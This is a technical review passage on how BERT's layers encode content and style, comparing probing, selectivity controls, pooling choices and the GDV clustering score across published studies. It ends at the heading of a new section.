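# Where BERT Encodes Content and Style: Evidence from Layer-by-Layer Probing and Representation Geometry

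## Background: BERT's layers, content and style, and how layers are compared

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google released in 2018. It turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs use to sort, search or compare texts. It does this in stages called layers, and each layer computes a new set of vectors from the previous set. Anyone with a copy of the model can read out the vectors at any layer and look for information about the text's content (what it is about) and style (how it is written).

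Researchers disagree about where BERT encodes content and style. Some find style in the earliest layers and content a little later. Others find that content dominates at every layer, or that the style of individual authors is spread thinly across many layers. Still others argue that style can be detected at every layer but affects the model's output only at certain ones. These researchers do not all use the same definition of "style" or the same measurement, so their results have to be interpreted with both differences in mind.

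BERT is old for its field, but it is small, open and still in use. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, noted that many working search and classification systems still ran on the original model.

### From text to hidden states

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

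A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, using a fixed list of 30,000 words and word fragments. It keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into fragments. It also adds a special token, [CLS] (short for "classification"), before every text and a separator token after it. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so experiments on style have to use short texts or extracts.

Each token then gets a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three parts learned in training: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second passage of the input. This is the input embedding, or layer 0. It doesn't yet depend on the surrounding words, so apart from the effect of position, "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans.

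The 12 layers then mix information between tokens. Each layer has 12 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors for every token, called the query, key and value. For each token, the head compares the query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. The layer combines the results of its heads, then runs them through a small network that handles each token separately. After each of these two steps, the layer adds the step's output to its input and rescales the sum. The layer's final output for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer. Counting the input embeddings, a text of 100 tokens yields 13 × 100 × 768 numbers, just under a million.

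Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so information from layer 0 can survive into much later layers. How much survives has to be measured. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, cites evidence that the early layers lose information about the identity of individual tokens as they take in context, and that the later layers then rebuild it.

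BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, on two tasks. In the main one, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and the model predicts what they originally were. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model can use the words on both sides of a picked token, which is why its name includes "bidirectional". In the other task, next-sentence prediction, the model receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original text, which it did half the time. Devlin and colleagues report 97% to 98% accuracy on this task.

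Information about topic and style could help BERT with its pretraining tasks, though neither is an explicit training target. The topic narrows down a missing noun, and the writer's habits help to decide between "while" and "whilst". Next-sentence prediction probably favours topic, since a passage taken from another document is usually about something else.

Later encoders changed how BERT was trained and, in some cases, how its layers work. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but trained it for longer, on 160GB of text instead of 16GB, and chose new tokens to mask each time the model saw a passage. It also dropped next-sentence prediction, which left results level or slightly better. ModernBERT (Warner and colleagues) drops that task too. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, with 30% of tokens masked, and accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Its base version keeps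 vectors of 768 numbers but has 22 layers. In every third layer a token can attend to the whole text, while in the others it attends only within a window of 128 tokens. Layer 5 of ModernBERT is therefore not equivalent to layer 5 of BERT, and a result about depth in one model may not hold in the other.

### Content and three kinds of style

Content is what a text says, including its topic, events and meaning. "Style" covers at least three things in this literature. The table shows variants of one plain sentence, each changing only one thing as far as possible.

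| What changes | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | The fox jumped for the grapes, missed them, and walked away. |
| Content | The crow dived for the cheese, caught it, and flew home. |
| Text type (now a mystery) | Someone had been at the vine by night, and the only clue was a line of fox prints leading away. |
| Authorial style | It must be owned that the fox, having leapt with more hope than judgement, withdrew from the grapes as though it had never cared for fruit. |
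| Surface style features | The fox jumped, and missed the grapes, and so, at last, it left. |

Style can also mean text type, a recognisable kind of writing. Krauss, Hösch and colleagues (2024) used this sense in *Analyzing Narrative Processing in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, where they had GPT-4 retell Aesop's fables as different text types, including an adventure tale, a children's story, a comedy, a mystery and science fiction. The difficulty is that changing the text type tends to add some new content. The mystery sentence in the table shows this, since mysteries have typical details of their own, such as clues and prints in the night.

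Authorial style means the habits that distinguish one writer from another on the same subject. To study it, Banerjee, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Exploring Narrative Clustering in Large Language Models*, took the openings of ten literary works, by authors from Shakespeare to Dan Brown, and had GPT-4 rewrite each opening in the style of the other nine authors. They therefore tested GPT-4's imitations of writers such as Dickens and Poe, which may exaggerate a writer's style or miss features a specialist would notice.

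Surface style features are properties that a program can count. Common examples are word length, punctuation and the rate of function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "and" or "of"). From the first row of the table to the last, the average word shrinks from 4.3 letters to 3.6, and punctuation rises from 3 marks in 11 words to 5 in 13. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tracks 13 markers of this sort, drawn from computational stylistics, to see how language models alter the personal stories that people ask them to improve.

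The three overlap because an author's habits show up partly in the counts, and children's stories have short words. But a model could encode a text's punctuation rate precisely and still contain no information that distinguishes Saki from O. Henry.

### One vector per text

A layer produces a vector for every token, while topic and style belong to the whole text. Experimenters have two usual ways of getting from many vectors to one. They can take the hidden state of the [CLS] token and ignore the rest, or they can average the hidden states of all $T$ tokens, which is called mean pooling:

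$$\bar{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$.

The [CLS] vector is the obvious candidate because BERT's designers meant it to represent the whole input after fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on their own task. Before fine-tuning, the final [CLS] vector is used only for next-sentence prediction, and Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation. RoBERTa and ModernBERT do not use the corresponding vector for next-sentence prediction either.

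Mean pooling ignores the order of the vectors it averages. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) gives the example of "dog chased human" and "human chased dog", which get the same embedding if each word has one fixed vector. Less information is lost in BERT's upper layers, where each hidden state already reflects the words around it.

Mean pooling tends to do better than the alternatives in direct comparisons. *Universal Text Representation from BERT* (2019) compared [CLS], the separator token, mean pooling and max pooling, and mean pooling did best in every category of task. The margin can depend on depth. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) used a nearest-neighbour classifier to identify languages and found mean pooling ahead of [CLS] by more than 10 points in the first and middle layers. In the last layers the two were close,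 and [CLS] was occasionally slightly better. The choice of pooling can therefore change the shape of a "style by layer" curve.

The [CLS] vector and the average differ most at layer 0. The [CLS] vector is the same for every text there, because the token, its position and its passage marker never vary. It therefore contains no information about content or style, and any score for it is meaningless. (Banerjee and colleagues count this level among their 13.) The layer-0 average is roughly a record of how often each token occurs, so topic words, commas and function words all affect it. Mean pooling therefore almost guarantees that a study will find surface features readable at the bottom of BERT.

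These vectors are also anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow part of the space instead of spreading evenly in all directions. Because they point in much the same direction, even unrelated texts look similar, which affects every comparison of distances.

How crowded vectors are is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, averaged the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions. The average was above 0 in every layer of BERT and generally rose with depth, though the next-to-last layer was much more crowded than the last. Pooled sentence vectors can be even more crowded. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports averages from 0.78 to 0.98 for random pairs of sentences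 in four Turkish encoders. If unrelated texts score 0.98, a score of 0.97 for two texts by the same author is not evidence that they are alike. Similarities from different layers are comparable only when each is measured against the average for random pairs in its own layer.

A few of the 768 dimensions often cause most of the distortion in cosine similarity. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 encoders and found that cosine similarity worked well where variance was evenly spread but worse than other measures where a few directions held most of the variance. Removing those directions largely fixed the problem. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasons to doubt the earlier view that anisotropy is simply a defect, including a result that a perfectly even space is not always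 compatible with clusters.

### Linear probes

One family of measurements trains a small model, a probe, to predict a property from the vectors. BERT itself stays frozen. The experimenter collects one vector $h$ per text from a single layer, trains the probe on some of the texts, tests it on the others, and repeats this for each layer. For a property with classes, such as the author, the standard linear probe is

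$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $A$ is a table of learned weights with one row per class and $b$ holds one offset per class. The product $Ah + b$ gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With ten authors, $A$ has 10 × 768 = 7,680 entries. The result is an accuracy, the share of new texts that the probe puts in the right class. For a property on a scale, such as average word length, the probe is a linear regression, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, and the usual score is

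$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. A perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0. On new texts the score can fall below 0.

Classes are linearly separable when flat boundaries can tell them apart. In 768 dimensions, flat boundaries can split 70 points in every possible way unless the points happen to line up in an unusual way. A linear probe can therefore fit any labels on 70 texts perfectly, even meaningless ones. Only its score on new texts is evidence that the representations encode the classes, and small datasets leave few texts for testing.

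Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, went after a related worry, that a high score may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn and not the vectors. They gave the probe a control task with meaningless answers. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. In the control task every distinct word got one of the same 45 labels at random and kept it throughout, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference:

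$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their vectors came from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT.

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

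The more powerful probe is only a tenth of a point more accurate and is far less selective, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Layer 1 gives more accurate probes than layer 2 but less selective ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is simply because probes can identify words more easily from layer 1. Any claim that a property "peaks" at some layer could likewise be reversed by comparing layers on selectivity instead of accuracy.

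A common control for whole texts is to shuffle the labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and averages the results. Shuffling is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's control, which gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels and apply them to new sentences. Shuffled labels follow no such rule, so the control score on new texts is near chance and selectivity is little more than accuracy above chance. With $R^2$, a probe that overfits shuffled values can also score well below 0, and subtracting that negative score inflates selectivity.

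A control can also test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained control probes on random labels fixed by position, to test whether its original probes were detecting where a hidden state fell in a chain of reasoning. An equivalent control for style would give all retellings of a fable the same random label, to measure how accurately a probe can predict labels from content alone.

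Selectivity has critics. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the part-of-speech probe reached 74.48% on a control task of the Hewitt and Liang kind, so it looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The method assumes that the vectors hold no information about the random labels, but those labels depend on words, which the vectors hold information about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes low selectivity only as a sign that one cannot tell what the probe has exploited.

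Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, experimenters have to intervene, for instance by activation patching, in which they swap hidden states between two runs and observe the output.

### Clustering and the GDV

The other family of methods involves no training and measures whether texts with the same label already lie close together. The most important score for BERT and style is the generalized discrimination value (GDV), which *How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2018) introduced for neural networks in general. The GDV is computed from $N$ texts, each represented by a vector of $D$ numbers and assigned to one of $K$ classes.

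Start by scaling each dimension separately. Subtract its mean over all the texts, divide by its standard deviation, and halve the result:

$$s_{n,d} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{x_{n,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Next, take each class $C_k$ in turn and average the straight-line distances between all pairs of texts inside it. Call this $\bar{d}(C_k)$. Then take each pair of classes and average the distances from the texts of one to the texts of the other, $\bar{d}(C_k, C_m)$. Finally, average both quantities over the classes, subtract the between-class figure from the within-class figure, and divide by the square root of the dimension:

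$$\mathrm{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\bar{d}(C_k) - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<m}\bar{d}(C_k,C_m)\right)$$

Suppose texts about the same fable lie 18.0 apart on average in BERT-base and texts about different fables 19.9 apart. The square root of 768 is 27.7, so the GDV is (18.0 − 19.9) / 27.7, or about −0.07. Labels unrelated to the positions give a value around 0, and tighter, better separated groups give more negative values. For comparison, Schilling and colleagues found a GDV of −0.72 for two clearly separated clouds of points in a plane and −0.14 for two that overlapped heavily.

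The scaling step corrects part of the anisotropy problem. Subtracting the mean removes the direction that all the vectors share, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps one large dimension from dominating the others. Correlated dimensions are still counted several times. Distances grow with the number of dimensions, so dividing by $\sqrt{D}$ allows comparisons between layers of different widths.

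A value of −1 means perfect clustering for two classes of equal size, though people often read it that way for any number of classes. Since the scaling fixes the total spread of the data, the lowest possible value for $K$ classes of equal size is $-\sqrt{K/(2(K-1))}$, which is about −0.76 for seven classes and −0.75 for ten. This difference is small enough to ignore when one study compares seven text types with ten fables, but scores for two classes and ten classes are not quite comparable.

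Schilling and colleagues prefer the GDV to classifier accuracy because it adds nothing to the network. Measuring accuracy at a hidden layer requires training an extra component, so the score reflects both the network and that component. Krauss and colleagues make the same argument against probes in BERT. The argument is fair, but avoiding training also has a drawback. A probe can give weight to the dimensions that carry a feature and ignore the rest, while the GDV counts all 768 equally, even those unrelated to the feature.

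A linear probe tests whether some combination of the 768 numbers predicts the label, while the GDV tests whether the label accounts for much of the overall distance between texts. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) found that plain BERT vectors, compared directly by similarity, did worse on sentence-similarity tasks than averages of GloVe vectors, an older method with one fixed vector per word. But with a trained logistic regression on top, BERT's [CLS] vectors averaged 84.66 on a set of classification tasks, against 81.52 for GloVe. The tasks differed, so this is not a clean test, but it does suggest that vectors can hold a good deal of usable information that their distances do not show. Similarly, a probe could easily predict a feature of style whose GDV is close to 0.

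## The view that style comes first and meaning later

One account of BERT is that its lower layers encode wording and its higher layers encode meaning, so style appears before content. This is reasonable to expect because the input embeddings already hold every token and its position, which is enough to count commas or measure word length. Meaning also depends on the surrounding words, and a token's representation can take in more information from them at each layer. If style is mostly wording and content is mostly meaning, style should be readable at lower layers than content.

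Krauss and colleagues report this order for text types and stories. Their result fits an older claim that BERT's layers follow the order in which linguists traditionally analyse a sentence, from words to grammar to meaning. Two papers made that claim popular in 2019.

### Ten tasks on single sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, tested every layer of BERT-base on ten tasks. For each task, they trained a small classifier at each layer to predict a property of a sentence from its [CLS] vector. They also ran the tasks on a copy of BERT with random weights to see how much of each score came from BERT's training.

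The table gives their scores as percentages. The last column gives the layer where the real model outscores the untrained copy by the most.

| Group | What the classifier predicts | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 | layer 3 |
| Surface | Which word from a list the sentence contains | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 | layer 4 |
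| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 | layer 6 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 | layers 9 and 10 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 | layer 9 |
| Semantic | Tense | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 | layer 9 |
| Semantic | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 | layer 9 |
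| Semantic | Whether the object is singular or plural | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 | layer 1 |
| Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb replaces the original | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 | layer 12 |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 | layer 9 |

Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and semantics in the upper layers. The claim about surface information is well supported. Scores on both surface tasks peak by layer 4 and fall by more than 20 points by layer 12. Training causes the drop for sentence length, since an untrained copy of the model still scores 90.9% at layer 12.

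The evidence that the top layers encode semantics is much weaker. Rogers and colleagues call the conclusion surprising because only one semantic task has its best score at the last layer, while scores on three others peak around the middle and then drop considerably. Scores on the remaining task, tense, stay within 0.3 points of one another from layer 6 to layer 11, so its peak at layer 9 means little. Peaks also depend on the baseline, since subtracting the untrained model's accuracy moves the object task's peak from layer 7 to layer 1.

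Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, measured how weakly the type of task predicts its best layer. They ranked ten tasks by group (surface 1, syntactic 2, semantic 3) and compared this ranking with the tasks' best layers using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for unrelated rankings. Tau was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. When every task had to take a different layer, the values were 0.455 and 0.049. So the data separate surface tasks from the rest, but barely separate syntax from semantics. The group names are also debatable, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and number arguably belong to grammar.

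A further experiment by Jawahar and colleagues is better evidence that depth matters, because it keeps the task the same and varies only its difficulty. The classifier had to predict whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. This is easy in "the dogs bark" and harder in "the dogs near the gate by the old barn bark", where singular nouns come between the subject and the verb. With no such nouns, accuracy rose from 90.9% at layer 1 to 95.7% at layer 8, a gain of about 5 points. With four, it rose from 20% at layer 1 to 48.9% at layer 9, a gain of about 29 points. The best layer barely changed as the subject and verb got further apart, but the lower layers fell much further behind it.

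### Learned layer weights

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used a different design, edge probing, in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Their probe receives the hidden states of one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label for them. Given "stole" and "the grapes", for instance, it might have to label the grapes as the thing stolen. The same design works for parts of speech, grammatical relations, types of name (person, place, organisation), semantic roles and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing).

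Their probe does not read one layer at a time. It reads a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights during training:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ rescales the result. A large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. The centre of gravity sums this up as an average layer:

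$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of probes with access to more and more layers. The first could use only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, and so on. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" is

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

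Suppose a probe scores 80 with layer 0 alone, 88 with layer 1 added and 90 with layer 2 added, and then stops improving. The gains are 8 and 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2.

On these measures, the tasks followed the order of a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, then parsing, names, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences didn't always follow it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probe first labelled Toronto as a place and changed the label to an organisation (the team) somewhere between layers 3 and 7. But it had already identified Toronto's semantic role, as the one acted on, by layer 2 or 3, so a supposedly later step came before an earlier one. Tenney and colleagues present the order as a tendency across many sentences and say that higher-level information can lead to revisions of lower-level decisions.

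When one of these averages falls near the middle, the property may be in the middle layers or spread across every layer. In BERT-base, for example, the centre of gravity is 6.0 whether a probe gives equal weight to all 13 levels or uses only layer 6.

Niu and colleagues argue that this affects the central result. The expected layers match the traditional order closely (a correlation of 0.933 across the eight tasks), but the centres of gravity match it only weakly (0.319, which could easily be chance). How evenly the gains are spread over the layers matches the order almost as well as the expected layers do (an absolute correlation of 0.869), so the tasks that look "late" also have the most dispersed gains. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the largest gain for every task came in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came in the first layer. These data are consistent with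 a pipeline, but they are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running side by side through the whole model, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

A probe may also give a layer a large learned weight simply because the layer's vectors are short and need scaling up, as Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*. This is a serious problem in XLNet, another language model of the period, whose input embeddings are far shorter than its later vectors. BERT's vectors stay at roughly the same length across layers, so its results are more reliable, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could matter.

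They therefore probed each layer separately with another measure, minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The easier the labels are to learn from the vectors, the shorter the message. At BERT's best layer, the message for grammatical relations was about 15 times shorter than a plain list of labels, and the one for coreference about 4.6 times shorter. In BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA (a model trained to spot replaced tokens), this compression rose from the bottom to the middle layers and fell towards the end. The curve was centred on earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and on deeper layers in ELECTRA.

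Even in one model, the answer can depend on how linguists label the data. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested this on multilingual BERT-base with three systems for labeling semantic roles. PropBank has a few numbered roles closely tied to grammar. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument. FrameNet ties its roles to particular situations, so a purchase has a Buyer and a Seller. The sentences were the same for all three systems, which had 5, 23 and 189 labels respectively in the English data.

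For the verb, the PropBank probe relied on the same layers as a probe for grammatical relations, whereas the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on layers that hold information about individual words. This makes sense, because VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by meaning or behaviour before assigning roles. In German, the PropBank probe relied on word-level layers like the other two. The German labels were converted from FrameNet-style data, and they have PropBank's numbered form but are consistent within each FrameNet situation. So changing how people assigned the labels changed which layers the probe relied on in the same model. The broad order of tasks was the same in both languages, with simple word tasks relying on low layers and judging whether one sentence follows from another relying on deep ones.

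### Ten fables in seven versions

Krauss and colleagues measured both style and content on the same texts, whereas none of the experiments above was designed to measure style. They used ten of Aesop's fables, each in its original form and in GPT-4's retellings as six other text types, for a total of 70 texts of at most about 400 words. They instructed GPT-4 to keep the core message but allowed it to be creative with setting and style, then checked each version for length and content.

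Every text has two labels, its fable and its text type. The researchers ran all 70 texts through BERT-base without further training and kept only the [CLS] vector after each of the 12 layers. They then calculated the GDV at each layer twice, once with the texts grouped by fable and once with them grouped by text type.

Text types were best separated after layer 1, and fables after layers 4 and 5. Both groupings then became less distinct before improving again in the last layers. Krauss and colleagues conclude that BERT processes writing style earlier than narrative content, and that its layers specialise even though they all have the same design.

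The text types are least distinct at layer 7, because their GDV score rises from layer 1 to layer 7 and the paper defines a higher GDV as worse separation. One remark in the paper wrongly describes this rise as "indicating maximum class separation or clustering". The main result follows the definition, so the error doesn't affect it.

The separation was also slight. A second score, calculated without the labels, measures how much the points cluster. It is 1 when they are spread evenly and lower when they form clusters. It stayed above 0.847 at every layer and was a little lower in layers 1 to 4 than later. Someone looking at the 70 points without labels would not find seven or ten groups. Texts with the same label lie somewhat closer together than texts with different labels, and the layer results describe changes in that tendency.

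BERT's design limits what "style" can consist of at layer 1. The [CLS] vector at layer 0 never varies, so each attention head in layer 1 compares the same [CLS] query with the keys of the other tokens, and those keys depend only on each token's identity and position. The [CLS] vector after layer 1 can therefore reflect which tokens a text contains and where they are, but not yet how one word changes the meaning of another. If text types separate best at this layer, they do so through vocabulary, punctuation and length. The 93.9% for sentence length at layer 1 shows that the [CLS] vector already carries length.

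This supports the claim that style comes first, since it explains why layer 1 would be enough. It also weakens the claim, because changing the text type also changes some of the content. Words such as "spaceship" and "detective" are already available at layer 1, so some of the early "style" is probably genre content.

A similar doubt applies to the fables. In the results of Jawahar and colleagues, which also come from [CLS] vectors in BERT-base, accuracy at detecting a particular word is highest at layers 4 (69.8%) and 5 (69.2%), the same two layers at which the fables separate best. Most versions of "The Lark and Her Young Ones" presumably mention larks, so the fables may separate there because the [CLS] vector records nouns best at those layers, not because it represents the plot. Those results come from single sentences rather than fables, and the match could be a coincidence. An experimenter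 could test this explanation by swapping the animals between fables and checking whether the versions still group by plot.

The two scores also affect each other slightly. Each fable appears once in each text type, so two texts of the same type never share a fable, while a tenth of the pairs from two different types do. Any grouping by fable therefore reduces the measured separation between text types by about a tenth of the fable effect. This could explain a small part of the decline in text-type separation from layer 1 to the middle layers.

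The view that style comes first and meaning later can't explain the last layers, where the scores for style and content both improve. Krauss and colleagues suggest that these layers merge information about the two. Another possible explanation is next-sentence prediction, a pretraining task that used BERT's final [CLS] vector. Topic and genre both help to judge whether two passages belong together, so training may have brought both back into that vector. In either case, style scores dip in the middle layers and then rise again, which a simple order from style to content doesn't predict.

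The evidence comes from 70 texts, all written by one language model and each represented by a single vector. The paper doesn't compare its results with shuffled labels, so it is hard to tell how large a difference between layers could arise by chance. The pattern also doesn't simply carry over to other kinds of style, since Banerjee and colleagues found only weak grouping when they used authors instead of text types.

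### Properties of single words

Experiments on single words offer much more data, but they concern the properties of words rather than the style of whole texts. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) examines 58 properties that psychologists use to describe English words. Some concern usage, such as how common a word is or the age at which people learn it. Others concern experience and feeling, such as how concrete a word is, how strongly people associate it with touch, or how pleasant it seems (its valence). Most are averages of people's ratings or reaction times.

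They tested five encoders, including BERT-large, and five far larger models that predict the next token, such as Qwen3-32B. They drew 4,000 words at random from a pool of 9,966, trained linear probes on every layer for every property, and repeated this ten times.

A word's vector changes with its context, so they also compared three ways of obtaining one. They gave the model the word alone, put it in a fixed sentence asking what the word means, or averaged its vectors over 50 sentences from the web.

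The order from usage to experience appeared across the models, with word frequency peaking early and concreteness and valence later. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the properties in each model by average depth. With the 50-sentence averages, the rank correlation between any two models was above 0.30, and it exceeded 0.70 between some models of the same type. Leaving out word frequency and the other properties that come from counting words in texts made little difference. This is the best evidence for an order by depth, because it covers many properties and doesn't depend on one model or one set of 70 texts.

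But the peaks are only slightly higher than much of the network. With words in context, probes kept 80% to 90% of their best selectivity through large parts of each model. The average-depth measure can hide this because it subtracts the worst layer's score before averaging. For example, if a property scored 0.50 at every layer of BERT-large except layer 18, where it scored 0.55, its average depth would be exactly layer 18, even though a probe could read it almost as well at any other layer.

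The method of obtaining the vectors also affected the results. Words alone gave lower scores, which peaked more sharply and in later layers. Adding context raised the typical selectivity by 0.112 and flattened the curves. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of model, and they warn against relying on a single method to locate a property.

Their choice of score also affects how late the properties seem to peak. $R^2$ on their control task, which used shuffled values, fell as low as −0.58, and scores that low can greatly inflate selectivity. In the encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 7.4% of the peaks by selectivity but 29.7% by plain $R^2$. By selectivity, no property in any model peaked at the final layer.

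This order has mixed implications for style. Common, early-learned words do much to make a children's story read like one, so finding word frequency in the lower layers supports the idea that some style can be read there. Emotional tone peaks in later layers and is harder to classify as style or content, because it can come from the events or from how they are told.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to models with 8 billion parameters, for two kinds of information about words in six languages. One is a word's identity, meaning its dictionary entry, so "sang" and "sings" both count as "sing". The other is its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

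In English, linear probes identified a word's dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers. Accuracy fell with depth, most steeply in the encoders, the group that includes BERT. For inflection, accuracy stayed near 90% to 100% in all layers. Inflection is part of the wording, so low-level features are not necessarily confined to low layers. Present-tense and past-tense texts therefore differ at every depth, and tense is a choice of style in storytelling.

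Li and Subramani also compared the full hidden states with the output of the attention heads alone. In the middle layers, probes on the full hidden states identified 60% to 90% of words, while probes on the attention output identified only 20% to 40%. This is consistent with word identity surviving mainly because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it.

Li and Subramani found that selectivity for word identity was close to zero at every depth, and they infer that the high early accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because their control task is of the Hewitt and Liang kind. A probe that can recognise word forms will also succeed at the control task, so selectivity is almost bound to be near zero. A more serious concern, which they raise themselves, is that there are far more dictionary words than inflections. This makes word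 identity harder to predict and may explain some of the decline.

### A rough order without fixed layers

The experiments agree most about the early layers. Word identity, word frequency and sentence length are easiest to read there, while relations between distant words are easier to read in deeper layers. These results hold for both sentence and word vectors and across several kinds of probe. Most of this pattern follows from the model's design, since it must represent individual words before it can combine them.

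It is harder to tie a task to a specific layer. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that learns separate layer weights for each sentence, and ran it on the ten sentence tasks with 20 random starting points. The layer with the largest weight varied from sentence to sentence. The standard deviation was more than one layer for six of the ten tasks, and 2.4 layers for tense. The amount of variation also differed between runs that were identical except for their starting point. On the task with swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers in one run and 0.8 in another.

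The probe was much more consistent in which words it used. It used the verb for tense and the subject for the subject's number, usually at every layer. The exception was syntax tree depth, for which it relied more on prepositions at around layer 3 and on nouns at around layer 7. A strict pipeline would handle both parts of speech at one stage.

Fine-tuning can also change which layers hold linguistic information. When Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their three models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, this information usually became concentrated in earlier layers, because the last layers lost much of it as they adapted to the new task. A claim such as "layer 4 encodes the story" could therefore be true of BERT as Google released it but not after a few hours of further training.

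Style and content both have parts at the level of words and at the level of relations, so an order from words to relations is not an order from style to content. Much of a text's topic is in its nouns, which are available from the start, while much of a writer's style is in sentence structure, which BERT has to build up. In the ten-task results, sentence length peaks at layer 3, word content at layer 4 and the depth of the syntax tree at layer 6. A study that measured style by sentence length would therefore find it one layer before word content, while a study that measured it by the use of nested clauses would find it two layers after.

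## The view that content dominates and authorial style barely registers

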